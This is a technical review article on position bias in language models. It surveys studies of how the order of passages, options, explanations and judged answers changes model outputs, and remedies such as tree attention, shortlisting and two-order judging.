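| Llama (6) | 64.5% | 51.9% | 51.5% | 50.5% | 59.2% |
| Qwen (11) | 71.5% | 31.4% | 55.7% | 64.9% | 63.1% |
| Gemma (4) | 70.3% | 58.8% | 55.9% | 63.4% | 67.1% |
| All 21 | 69.3% | 42.5% | 54.5% | 60.5% | 62.8% |

Blocking gives the best evidence in Llama and Gemma, where it lowered accuracy to close to the passage-last level. This is the expected result if the loss occurs because the options lack access to the passage. In Qwen, blocking lowered accuracy to 31.4%, far below the passage-last level, so it must have disrupted something else as well. The paper's text reports drops of 25 to 28 points for all three families, but the results for individual models show average drops of 13 points for Llama, 40 for Qwen and 11 for Gemma.

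Patching helped Qwen and Gemma but not Llama. Only Gemma responded to both interventions as the explanation predicts. Repeating the options raised every model's average, but it also put a second copy of the options next to the answer, so the gain may not come only from giving the options access to the passage.

One of the paper's results fits the explanation less well. The gap was 22.4 points when the correct answer was A and 9.9 when it was D. Ok and Lee suggest that the gap is smaller for D because D is nearer the passage, but under causal attention neither A nor D can attend to a passage that comes later. A tendency to answer "D" when unsure would produce the same pattern.

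When a model writes out its reasoning, the tokens it generates can draw on both the passage and the options. With the instruction "Let's think step by step", the average gap fell to 7.5 points. But accuracy also fell in both arrangements, to 58.1% with the passage first and 50.6% with it last, so the smaller gap did not come from better passage-last answers. The scoring also changed, from reading probabilities to extracting a letter from the text. The result was clearer for Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview with its built-in reasoning off. The same instruction raised its accuracy from 87.4% to 92.9% with the passage first and from 75.5% to 90.9% with it last.

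### Position encodings

Causal attention determines which tokens are available but does not directly represent how far away they are. Models get this information from a position encoding. The most common kind, rotary position embedding (RoPE), rotates the two lists of numbers that attention compares, each by an angle proportional to its token's position. The attention score then depends on the distance between the tokens and tends to fall as they move apart. A simpler kind, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty proportional to distance from the score. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) distinguishes position encodings, which concern how a model represents order, from position bias, which concerns how the architecture processes it.

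*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that order can affect a standard model's computation only through causal attention and the position encoding, because all the other operations work on each token's hidden state separately. In a test with 20 documents, causal attention generally favoured distant documents, while RoPE, the position encoding, generally favoured nearby ones.

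PINE makes a model's answer independent of document order without retraining. It lets documents attend to each other in both directions, while tokens within a document still attend only to earlier ones. It then replaces the documents' original positions with new ones based on relevance, with the most relevant nearest. The proof is that the hidden states entering the first layer don't depend on document order and each layer preserves this independence, so the answer doesn't depend on document order either.

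With Llama 3 70B, PINE performed about as well on average as ordinary inference. It scored 1.2 points higher with 10 documents and 2.0 points lower with 20. But it took about eight times as long with 20 documents. It also applies only to parts that the user declares interchangeable, such as documents or candidate answers, so it doesn't determine where the passage should go relative to the question.

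### Why early tokens gain influence

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how causal attention acts over many layers. The first token can draw only on itself. Every later token draws partly on the first, both directly and through the tokens in between, so the first token's share of the information in later tokens grows with each layer. The table shows where the third token's information comes from when three tokens each spread their attention evenly over themselves and any tokens before them.

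| Layers | From the first token | From the second | From the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| 4 | 89% | 10% | 1% |

Wu and colleagues prove that in an attention-only network with bounded weights and no position encoding, the first token's share of influence approaches 100% as layers are added, regardless of the text. A position encoding that favours nearby tokens counteracts this. For ALiBi with a penalty of *m* per token and *t* layers, they find that influence peaks about *t* ÷ (*e*^*m* − 1) tokens back. With a penalty of 0.1, the peak is about 190 tokens back after 20 layers and 380 after 40. A stronger penalty moves the peak closer.

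In real models with many layers, the first token does not take over completely. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, attribute this to residual connections, which carry each token's hidden state forward and add the result of attention to it. If the third token in the example kept half of its state at every layer and filled the other half by attention, it would hold 20% of its original information after four layers instead of 1%. Residual connections therefore favour recent tokens. Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that the first token takes over only if the weight on attention, summed over the layers, grows without limit.

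Together, these forces often give the first and last tokens more influence than the middle ones. Nelson Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in accuracy. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the calculation by Herasimchyk and colleagues matched the measured influence of each token with an average error of 0.09, compared with 0.62 for a calculation without residual connections.

### Architecture or training data

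Wu and colleagues separated the two causes by training small networks from scratch on artificial data to find the one item among eight that matched a query. Even when the match was equally likely at every position, networks with more layers favoured early items more strongly. This bias came from the architecture, since nothing in the data favoured any position.

Wu and colleagues then trained two-layer networks on data in which the match was always first or last. Networks with a position encoding learned to favour both ends and did worse when the match was in the middle. A network with causal attention but no position encoding learned to favour only the beginning. The weakness in the middle appeared only with this training data, so they conclude that data also contribute to it.

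Herasimchyk and colleagues instead derive the stronger influence of both ends of the input from the architecture. However, their calculation uses attention patterns and the weight on residual connections from trained models, and training had already shaped both. It therefore shows how a trained model's components combine to favour the two ends, but not that an architecture would favour them regardless of its training data. A model can also give a token little weight and still use it correctly, so influence is not a measure of accuracy.

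Because of the model's architecture, moving the passage always changes the computation. The architecture also biases deep networks somewhat towards early tokens. How much the final answer changes depends on what the model has learned. The exam results of Li and colleagues are consistent with this, since GPT-5.2 had a much larger gap in Chinese than in English even though the architecture was the same.

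### Explaining before or after choosing

The order of the output matters for the same reason as the order of the input. A model can use its explanation to make a choice only if it writes the explanation first.

In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked three models to answer as Americans with a given political party and housing situation. The questions were about support for affordable housing an eighth of a mile or two miles from home. Each model answered 90 sets of matched prompts in three formats: the choice alone, the choice followed by a brief explanation, and the explanation followed by the choice. Each set had four answers, which gave 360 comparisons between the choice-only format and each of the other two.

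| Model | Choice changed, explanation after | Choice changed, explanation before | Average shift in support, explanation before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% | −0.16 |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% | −0.01 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% | −0.36 |

The models sampled their answers at temperature 0.7, so these rates need a baseline for how often answers vary between runs of the same prompt. Cai and colleagues did not report repeated runs, but the explanation-after format is a reasonable substitute because it differs from the choice-only format mainly in what the model writes after choosing. Subtracting the explanation-after rate leaves an increase of 34 percentage points for Gemma, 17 for Qwen and 9 for Phi. Without this subtraction, Phi would look more sensitive to early explanations than Qwen.

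Gemma and Qwen became less supportive on the four-point scale when they explained their choice before making it. Phi's changes nearly cancelled out, with 15.3% of its choices becoming less supportive and 14.4% more supportive. Explanations written before the choice also mentioned distance more often, by over 30 percentage points for Qwen and Phi and by 14 points for Gemma. An explanation focused on how close the project is could plausibly lower support for it, but the experiment did not vary the content of the explanations to test this.

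### Following a change of wording into the hidden states

Researchers can also look for the effect of equivalent instructions in the hidden states. In *StateSwap*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same multiple-choice questions under two separate instructions, one to identify the correct option and the other to identify the incorrect ones. Each question had one correct answer, so both instructions lead to the same choice. They added a new token with no learned meaning to the end of each prompt and recorded its hidden state. The states for the two instructions were mixed in the early layers, clearly separate in the middle layers and less separate towards the end.

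Separation alone is weak evidence, because the two prompts contain different words. Gao and colleagues therefore ran each question with one instruction but replaced the added token's middle-layer hidden states with those from the run using the other instruction. Accuracy rose by 0.9 to 4.4 percentage points across two models, two tests and both instructions. The overlap between the questions a model answered correctly under the two instructions also rose, by 1.2 to 5.3 points. Random replacements disrupted the responses much more, but the same swap at the prompt's last ordinary token had little effect.

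The swap therefore affects the answer, but it does not simply transfer one instruction's behaviour to the other. On a Chinese medical test, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 77.1% when asked for the correct option and 74.4% when asked for the incorrect ones. With the swap, both scores rose, to 80.3% and 77.5%, whereas a pure transfer should have lowered the first and raised the second. This is possibly because the model benefits from combining two views of the same question. The method also depends heavily on the position of the added token. When Gao and colleagues moved it earlier in the prompt, more than 95% of the responses were incoherent or invalid.

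## Decision models with long lists of options

A clinic might want software that reads each incoming message and sends it to repairs, billing or training. Developers have begun to use decision models for this kind of work. These models return probabilities instead of text, such as 0.83 for repairs, 0.12 for billing and 0.05 for training. A program can use these numbers directly.

TypeSafe AI introduced the decision model Jev in September 2026, and OpenAI offers a similar service, the Decisions API. Other developers have released open models of the same type, often by adapting a small language model. Some of these models use the probabilities of the option letters. Others compare the hidden state at the end of the prompt with that at the end of each option, and assign higher probabilities to options that match better.

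Companies use these models to route documents, handle customer requests and choose the next tool for an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in several steps. Other software then acts on the choice, often without a person checking it. Huang, Teng and colleagues point out in *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) that the order of the options is seldom deliberate, because an agent inherits it from a tool registry or a page layout. Adding a tool to the registry could therefore change which of the existing tools the agent uses, and anyone who controls the order can influence the choice.

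Huang and colleagues also report that Jev's documentation warns of a tendency to favour the first option. In the political comparisons described earlier, Jev leaned slightly towards the second statement, so the direction may depend on the task.

### Ten models and up to 151 options

Liu and colleagues, at Cornell University, tested Jev, the Decisions API and eight open models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters on three kinds of task. The exam questions had up to ten options. In intent classification, the model matched a user's message to one of 60, 77 or 151 purposes, such as setting an alarm. In the web tasks, it chose the next element to click from ten candidates.

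Each question with *K* options appeared in *K* orders, which formed a Latin square. If *N* is the number of questions and *c* the number of orders in which the model answers a given question correctly, then:

average accuracy = (sum of *c* ÷ *K* over all questions) ÷ *N*

worst-case accuracy = (number of questions with *c* = *K*) ÷ *N*

Suppose a model answers each of three questions in four orders and is right 4, 3 and 0 times. Its average accuracy is (1 + 0.75 + 0) ÷ 3 = 58%, and its worst-case accuracy is 1 ÷ 3 = 33%. Liu and colleagues define retention as worst-case accuracy divided by average accuracy, which is 57% here.

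| Model | Ten exam options: average | Worst case | Flip rate | 151 intents: average | Worst case | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammoth 27B | 77.3% | 66.9% | 11.4% | 95.6% | 93.0% | 1.1% |
| Elephant 9B | 67.1% | 55.5% | 14.1% | 95.2% | 88.5% | 2.0% |
| d3-mini 4.5B | 56.5% | 45.4% | 16.2% | 94.9% | 88.5% | 1.9% |
| Jev | 81.3% | 69.8% | 9.6% | 88.3% | 71.4% | 5.4% |
| OpenAI Decisions API | 56.2% | 35.1% | 37.9% | 85.6% | 37.8% | 13.5% |

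All ten models scored lower on the worst-case measure. On the ten-option exam questions, retention ranged from 35.8% to 86.5%. Larger models tended to lose less, but Mammoth (27 billion parameters) lost only about three points less on these questions than d3-nano (2.2 billion).

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of list length by giving the models the same 200 messages with between 4 and 151 intents to choose from. The table shows how many percentage points worst-case accuracy fell below average accuracy.

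| Model | 4 options | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 151 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammoth 27B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Jev | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 7.4 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| OpenAI Decisions API | 2.1 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 19.1 | 38.2 | 47.8 |

The Decisions API retained 97.8% of its average accuracy with 4 options and 44.2% with 151.

### More options also mean more orders

Part of this decline could come from how Liu and colleagues measured it. They tried as many orders as there were options, so a question with 151 options had 151 chances to go wrong, compared with four for a four-option question. Suppose a model fails independently on 1% of calls. It would be right under every order on 96% of four-option questions (0.99⁴), but on only 22% of questions with 151 options (0.99¹⁵¹). A user who asks once would see the same 1% error rate with either list.

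According to the appendices, the lists are nested, so each shorter list contains the correct option and is part of every longer one. Harder messages therefore can't explain the decline. Liu and colleagues conclude that any change comes from the added options alone, but longer lists also have more possible orders, and nesting does not separate the effect of order from the effect of adding options.

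They also tested more orders of the same list. On 300 four-option exam questions, the worst-case accuracy of an open model called Kev 9B fell from 65.3% with four orders to 61.0% with all 24. If the model's failures had been independent and equally likely on every question, its worst-case accuracy would have fallen to about 8%. Failures evidently cluster on certain questions, so the 1% example greatly exaggerates the effect of extra orders. But this check covered only two versions of Kev, with lists of four and ten options, so it can't show how much extra orders contribute when there are 151 options.

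The effect can be larger in other models. Khan and L (2026), in *Maya a1*, studied Laya, an open decision model. Of the same 270 questions with 12 options, Laya changed its answer at least once on 26.7% when the options were shown in six orders and on 35.2% when they were shown in 24.

The flip rate in the first table largely avoids this problem because it averages over pairs of orders. If one order out of 151 produces a different answer from the rest, the question fails the worst-case test, but only 150 of the 11,325 pairs (1.3%) disagree. By this measure, the Decisions API was much less sensitive to order with 151 intents than with ten exam options. On the intent questions that it got wrong at least once, it was right in about 77% of the orders on average. Question difficulty seems to affect sensitivity to order at least as much as list length does.

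Liu and colleagues give flip rates only for the full lists, so their results can't show whether a single reordering is more likely to change the choice when the list is longer. Huang and colleagues compared just two orders at every length, using Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B as decision models on two classification tasks. The average flip rate rose from 5.7% with four options to 14.4% with 20. So at least up to 20 options, the flip rate grows with list length even when the number of orders compared stays the same.

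Any variation in a hosted model's answers to identical requests also lowers its worst-case accuracy. In *JevBench*, Feng (2026) sent identical requests to 22 decision models on local hardware and found no variation, but two of five hosted models varied slightly. Over 151 calls, the 1.4% variation in the replays described earlier could account for some of Jev's 17-point drop.

In web tasks, failures accumulate across the steps of a task rather than across different orders. On 190 tasks with at least five steps, eight of the ten models had kept less than half of their average accuracy by the fifth step. Mammoth's retention fell from 88.8% at the first step to 53.8% at the fifth. By the tenth step, changing the order of the options changed the path of choices more than half the time for nine models and 46.6% of the time for the other.

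Even a small flip rate at each step can change many multi-step paths. Mammoth's choice at a single step differed between two orders 5.1% of the time. If changes at different steps were independent, 41% of its ten-step paths would differ. The prompts always listed the correct previous actions, so the models never had to continue from their own mistakes. A real agent that clicks the wrong element may land on a different page, and the test does not measure what happens then.

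### Eight remedies on one model

Liu and colleagues compared remedies by applying each to the same decision model. They built it from Qwen3-1.7B and trained it on 891,107 questions in which the correct option was equally likely to appear in any position. The table shows averages over their seven test sets, except in the last column, which gives the median time to answer one question with 151 options.

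| Remedy | Average accuracy | Worst-case accuracy | Flip rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9% | 57.5% | 12.7% | 41 ms |
| Dividing out a preference for each position | 67.9% | 55.4% | 13.0% | about the same |
| Rescaling each position | 68.0% | 57.5% | 12.6% | about the same |
| Training twice on reshuffled options | 68.6% | 58.8% | 11.6% | about the same |
| Averaging over eight random orders | 68.7% | 65.1% | 4.7% | 268 ms |
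| Shortlisting, then averaging | 68.5% | 68.5% | 0% | 2,768 ms |
| Encoding each option separately | 60.5% | 60.5% | 0% | 170 ms |
| Tree attention, without retraining | 66.8% | 66.8% | 0% | 44 ms |
| Tree attention, with training | 67.9% | 67.9% | 0% | 44 ms |

The two calibration methods apply the same correction to a given position on every question. One is PriDe, applied here to positions instead of letters. The other uses questions with known answers to fit a scaling factor for each position. Neither helped, and Liu and colleagues infer that the model's sensitivity to position varied from question to question.

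PriDe made results worse mainly on the three small test sets. It used 5% of the questions to estimate the model's position preferences, which is only ten questions in a set of 200. There was probably also little bias to correct, because the correct answers in the training data were evenly spread over the positions. PriDe might help more with a model that generally favours the first option strongly.

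Shuffling the options during training helped slightly. The model was trained on the whole training set two or four times, with the options in every question reordered each time. After four passes, its worst-case accuracy was 9.5 points below its average, compared with 14.2 points for a model trained on the same questions four times in a fixed order. But repeated training also lowered accuracy on the kinds of test that were absent from the training data.

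Averaging over more random orders narrows the gap between average and worst-case accuracy, which fell from 10.4 points to 7.0 with two orders, 5.0 with four and 3.5 with eight. The remaining remedy, averaging over all rotations of the list, is missing from the table because it needs one pass per option for each answer, which was too many to test on the two longest lists. With 151 options, each answer took almost five seconds. On the ten-option exam questions, ten rotations left a slightly larger gap than eight random orders, perhaps because rotation keeps most options next to the same neighbours.

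Encoding each option separately makes order irrelevant, because the model processes every option without seeing the question or the other options, and compares the results only at the end. It also lowers average accuracy by more than seven points. The loss was largest on questions with a negation, where accuracy was 44.4%, compared with 68.0% for the original model. When asked which item is not an electromagnetic wave, the separate-encoding model picked X-rays instead of the correct answer, sound. It seems to have matched the options to the topic of the question and missed the "not".

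### How tree attention separates the options

Tree attention lets each option draw on the question but not on the other options. Suppose the clinic's message and question take up 20 tokens. The options, three team names of two tokens each, follow in the order repairs, billing, training.

| Part | Ordinary position | Can draw on | Position with tree attention | Can draw on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs | 21–22 | Question, itself | 21–22 | Question, itself |
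| Billing | 23–24 | Question, repairs, itself | 21–22 | Question, itself |
| Training | 25–26 | Question, repairs, billing, itself | 21–22 | Question, itself |
| Final token | 27 | Everything | 23 | Everything |

In the ordinary layout, moving "billing" to the front changes both its position and which other options it can attend to. With tree attention, all three options start at position 21 and none can attend to another, so "billing" has the same hidden state in every order. The final token attends to all the options, adding up information from the same hidden states at the same positions. The order of the terms doesn't change a sum, so the model gives each team the same probability in every order. In practice, rounding can change which option wins when two are nearly tied. Liu and colleagues saw this in at most 0.06% of pairs of orders, and never at higher numerical precision.

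With tree attention, the model can't compare options while it processes them. This could matter for an option such as "none of the other teams", whose meaning depends on the rest of the list. The option's hidden state can't include information about the other teams, so the model can determine whether the option applies only at the final token. The list of 151 intents includes one for messages that fit none of the other 150. Tree attention scored 90.3% on that list, against 89.6% for the original model, but the average doesn't show how it handled that option.

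Across all seven test sets, the trained version matched the original model's average accuracy. Seeing the other options apparently contributed little to these answers, at least after the model was trained to do without it. Adding tree attention to the original model without retraining lowered its accuracy by 1.1 points. Comparing the two methods also shows that separate encoding loses accuracy because its options can't draw on the question. Tree attention hides the options from one another too, but it lets each option draw on the question, and it answered 68.1% of the negated questions correctly.

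Tree attention slowed training by about 20% per step and raised the median time on long documents from 413 to 598 milliseconds. It also requires changing how the model computes attention, which customers of a hosted service can't do. Invariance also doesn't guarantee the best answers. A 4-billion-parameter model with tree attention averaged 74.3% accuracy, while d3-mini, a model of about the same size without tree attention, averaged 78.9%. However, the two models had different training data, and their worst-case accuracies did not differ significantly.

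### A model that reads in both directions

Laya, a model with 421 million parameters, gives answers that depend on order even though it doesn't use causal attention. It attends to the whole prompt in both directions, so order can affect its answers only through the position encoding.

Khan and L tested Laya on 951 questions with 3, 5 or 12 options. They rotated the options in the shorter lists through all positions and used six random orders for the lists of 12. Laya changed its answer at least once on 25.8% of all the questions and on 19.7% of the English ones. It was right 77.1% of the time when the correct option came first and 67.0% when it came last.

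They then fine-tuned Laya in three ways on the same 2,818 examples. In the parallel layout, all the options start at the same position and can't attend to one another, as with tree attention. Laya's developers had implemented this layout but not used it in their published models.

| Version of Laya | Answer changed at least once | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 25.8% | 69.1% |
| Fine-tuned, options in fixed order | 11.4% | 86.6% |
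| Fine-tuned, options shuffled | 7.2% | 86.3% |
| Fine-tuned, parallel layout | 0.5% | 86.0% |

Most of the improvement from shuffled fine-tuning came from learning the task. Fine-tuning without shuffling lowered the original 25.8% by 14.4 points, and shuffling lowered it by another 4.2. The 4.2-point reduction is uncertain, because repeated training runs gave 7.2% to 9.6% with shuffling and 8.6% to 13.8% without. The advantage of the parallel layout is far larger than this variation between runs.

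When all 12 options had the same description, the released version gave its most favoured position 4.9 times as much probability as its least favoured. The ratio fell to 2.2 after fine-tuning with shuffled options and to 1.2 with the parallel layout. Shuffled training apparently teaches the model to rely on content but leaves a preference for certain positions when the descriptions don't distinguish the options. With the parallel layout, the model still showed label bias, favouring some option names over others.

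The language model Qwen3.8-27B wrote both the training and the test questions, so some of the gain in accuracy may come from learning that model's style. A model from another family agreed with its English test answers 94% to 99% of the time, so errors in those answers probably don't explain the large drop in flips. But this agreement doesn't show how well Laya would do on messages from real customers.

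### Shortlisting before comparing

Huang and colleagues developed Runoff, a method that works without changing the model and doesn't use the original order of the options. It first asks the model a yes-or-no question about each option separately and ranks the options by the resulting scores. It then keeps the smallest group of top options that holds at least 99% of the probability, with a minimum of three. Finally, the model compares these finalists once in each rotation of their ranking, and Runoff averages the log probabilities.

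The method follows from their analysis of 20-option questions. When shuffling the options changed the model's answer, at least one of the two answers was among its top three options more than 90% of the time. Shuffling also changed the answer more often when the model was unsure. It changed more than a third of Qwen3-8B's answers on questions where the model, judging each option alone, gave its top option a probability below 0.8, compared with 7% where that probability was at least 0.999.

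The probabilities the same model gave when it saw the full list were less informative. The top option's average probability stayed between 93% and 99.5%, whether or not the separate judgements were certain. Laya's reported confidence was a better indicator of which answers would change. Its answers changed on 54% of questions in the least confident third and 8% in the most confident third.

Huang and colleagues then moved only some of the options. Reordering the top three among the places they already held changed 14.0% of Qwen3-8B's answers, and reordering the other 17 while leaving the top three in place changed 15.3%. A preference for certain positions cannot explain the second result, because the top three kept their positions and letters. Options that the model has practically ruled out still affect its choice among the others. This helps explain why correcting for each position did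 so little in the tests by Liu and colleagues.

| Model | One listing: accuracy | Flip rate | All rotations: accuracy | Flip rate | Runoff: accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 22.8% | 66.8% | 11.6% | 65.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 73.0% | 14.4% | 73.8% | 7.1% | 72.2% | 0.0% |
| Jev 1.13 | 80.6% | 5.3% | 81.5% | 2.2% | 81.5% | 0.9% |
| Mercury Decide | 76.7% | 9.8% | 78.4% | 5.4% | 78.5% | 1.4% |
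| GPT-6 Luna | 75.4% | 13.2% | 77.2% | 6.6% | 77.0% | 0.0% |

The table shows averages over five test sets with 3 to 20 options. Jev and Mercury Decide, another hosted model, still changed a few answers under Runoff because they sometimes return different probabilities for identical requests. Runoff did worst on exam questions that require reasoning, where its shortlist more often left out the correct answer. On the ten-option exam questions, it scored lower than averaging over all rotations, by 1.5 points with Qwen3-8B and 3.1 with Gemma.

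Choosing the option with the best separate score gave the two open models an average accuracy of 63.3%, and adding the comparison of finalists raised it to 69.0%. A separate comparison matters more here than it did for tree attention. Tree attention also hides the options from one another, but its final token sees all of them, and training can teach the model to compare them there.

The two papers report different amounts of computation for Runoff. With 20 options and four finalists, the model processes 20 + 4² = 36 option descriptions, compared with 20² = 400 for all rotations. On one 20-option test with Qwen3-8B, Huang and colleagues measured 77 milliseconds for Runoff and 308 for all rotations. When Liu and colleagues applied Runoff to their smaller model, it needed about 98 passes per question with 151 options, so the shortlist must have held almost 100 of them. That model's separate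 judgements were evidently too evenly spread for a few options to reach 99% of the probability. Runoff's speed therefore depends on how decisively the model can judge each option alone.

Huang and colleagues also put Runoff into an agent that operates a computer. With Runoff, the agent completed 27 of 316 tasks instead of 21 using one model, and 14 instead of 9 using a smaller one. These differences are small enough that much of them could be due to chance. Runoff also changes which options the model compares, so the gain may not come from removing the effect of order.

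### Invariance without accuracy

Feng tested 21 open decision models against 50 rules that consistent probabilities should follow. One rule is that reordering the options must not change any option's probability. Another is that the probabilities of "yes" to a question and to its negation must add up to one. The models' overall scores ranged from 56.5 to 83.9 out of 100. A dummy model that ignored the text and gave every answer the same probability scored 89.4, although its accuracy was only 39.8%. It passed every reordering test because it never used the content of the options. High worst-case accuracy is harder to achieve this way, because the answers have to be right as well as stable.

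Feng's reordering test is stricter than the flip rate in one respect. It fails a model when reordering moves more than 0.05 of probability in total between the options, even if the choice stays the same. For example, reordering might change the probabilities of three teams from 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 to 0.62, 0.24 and 0.14. The model still chooses the same team, so the flip rate doesn't count this as a change. But if the clinic's software sends a message to a person whenever the top probability is below 0.65, a person would see this message only after the reordering.

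## Two candidates or two answers, and which is named first

Position bias is easiest to measure when a model compares two options, because a single swap covers both possible orders. Developers often have a model judge which of two other models' answers is better, then rank those models by its verdicts. A similar prompt can compare two applicants for a job or a loan.

### Verdicts that depended on the order

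Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*. They had GPT-4 and ChatGPT score pairs of answers to 80 questions. In each pair, one answer came from Vicuna-13B, a small open model, and the other from ChatGPT or the weaker Alpaca-13B. They instructed the judge in the prompt not to let the order of the answers affect its scores.

| Judge | Vicuna's opponent | Vicuna wins when first | Vicuna wins when second | Flip rate |
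|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 5.0% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 52.5% |

As judges, GPT-4 favoured the first answer and ChatGPT the second. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna won 66 of its 80 comparisons with ChatGPT when its answer came second, and lost nearly all of them when its answer came first.

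Both judges were more consistent when the opponent was Alpaca, whose answers were clearly worse than Vicuna's. GPT-4's verdicts also changed often when its two scores differed by one point or less, and rarely when they differed by three or more. But GPT-4 gave these scores itself, so a small gap may mean only that it failed to distinguish the answers.

According to *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), Shi and colleagues later introduced position consistency, which is 100% minus the flip rate, and preference fairness, which measures position bias. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that Shi and colleagues also found the bias strongest when the two answers were close in quality.

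### Close pairs and distant pairs

Human ratings give an independent measure of how close two texts are. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, used 200 school texts that teachers had compared for ease of understanding and 200 student essays with human grades. Six judges compared pairs of texts in both orders. In the table, the first two columns of figures cover the school texts. The last two show how often the judge favoured the text shown first when its verdict changed with the order.

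| Judge | Same verdict, closest quarter of pairs | Same verdict, most distant quarter | Changes favouring first, school texts | Changes favouring first, essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 72% | 90% | 61% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 96% | 97% | 3% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 70% | 92% | 89% | 2% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 73% | 97% | 89% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 57% | 96% | 99% | 86% |

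Every judge was more consistent on distant pairs. Four of the six judges mostly favoured the first text in one task and the second text in the other, so testing a judge on one task may not even show which position it favours on another.

Brocai and Becker argue that changed verdicts on close pairs do little damage to a ranking. They combine the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text a strength *θ* and sets the chance that text *i* beats text *j* at:

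P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*θᵢ* − *θⱼ*))

The stronger text wins 55% of the time if the strengths differ by 0.2, and 95% of the time if they differ by 3. Reversing a verdict changes the logarithm of its probability by the difference in strength. Under this model, a reversal between texts of similar strength is ordinary noise and tends to average out, while a reversal between texts of very different strength is strong evidence of a mistake.

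The results mostly support this. Gemma 3 4B changed its verdict on 78% of the school-text pairs, yet its ranking correlated at 0.68 with the teachers' ranking. GPT-5.4-nano changed only 22% of its verdicts, and its ranking had nearly the same correlation, 0.69. Across the twelve combinations of judge and task, ranking quality correlated at 0.90 with consistency on distant pairs. It correlated at 0.56 with overall consistency, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with twelve cases.

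This argument applies to rankings built from many comparisons. A user who compares two similar answers once has nothing to average. Brocai and Becker also expect close pairs to matter more as the leading models become harder to separate.

### Judges in 2026

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at temperature 0 and with built-in reasoning switched off. Among the 16 judges with a measured flip rate, the median was 9% on MT-Bench, a set of answer pairs with human preferences, and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set in which one answer is objectively better.

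The rate rose from 7.7% on MT-Bench to 25.3% on JudgeBench for Llama 3.3 70B, and from 12.7% to 38.0% for GPT-4o-mini. It fell by about two fifths for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which picked the correct answer on about 96% of JudgeBench items, compared with 66% for Llama and 68% for GPT-4o-mini. As with exam questions, order had the most effect on the models that were worse at identifying the right answer.

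Norman and colleagues measured position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that favored the first answer. On MT-Bench, this ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen3-8B, with Gemini 2.5 Flash at 12.5. GPT-5.4 showed more bias (8.3 points) than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini (1.3 points).

Small differences on this measure are unreliable. If every verdict named a winner, only changed verdicts could move the first answer's share away from 50%, so the bias could be at most half the flip rate. Llama 3.3 70B had a bias of 5.7 points, which is more than half its flip rate of 7.7%. Ties therefore probably lowered the first answer's share, which would give even an unbiased judge a score above zero.

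Qwen3-8B had the largest bias even though it was almost perfectly repeatable over identical runs (reliability 0.992 out of 1), so repeating the same prompt would not have revealed the bias.

Position bias also varies by task in current judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bias of only 4.1 points on MT-Bench, but it strongly preferred the second position in *BayesJudge*, where 908 of its verdicts depended on the order of the summaries. Of those, 794 favoured the second summary and one favoured the first. DeepSeek V4 Flash had 142 order-dependent verdicts on the same material.

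Order can still affect a judge that scores each answer alone, because the judge chooses the score from a list. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order of that list affected the choice for six judges on four datasets. The direction of the effect varied by model.

### Calling a disagreement a tie

The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and record a win only if the verdicts agree. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) does this with GPT-5.1 as the judge. *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* (2026) uses a similar rule and also records a tie if only one of the two verdicts is a tie. Judging its 500 pairs in both orders took 1,000 calls.

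Under this rule, a judge that always picks the first answer produces only ties. A judge that has no preference between two answers but picks whichever is first 80% of the time gives each answer a win in 16% of cases (0.8 × 0.2) and declares a tie in the other 68%. These false wins don't favour either answer.

The rule doubles the number of calls and discards many verdicts. *WARP* (2026) applied it with five judges, and Claude Sonnet 4 produced ties in 46% of comparisons. When the judges named a winner, they agreed with one another 85% to 100% of the time. *WARP* interprets a high tie rate as a sign of strong position bias, but equally good answers also produce ties. Telling these cases apart requires keeping both original verdicts.

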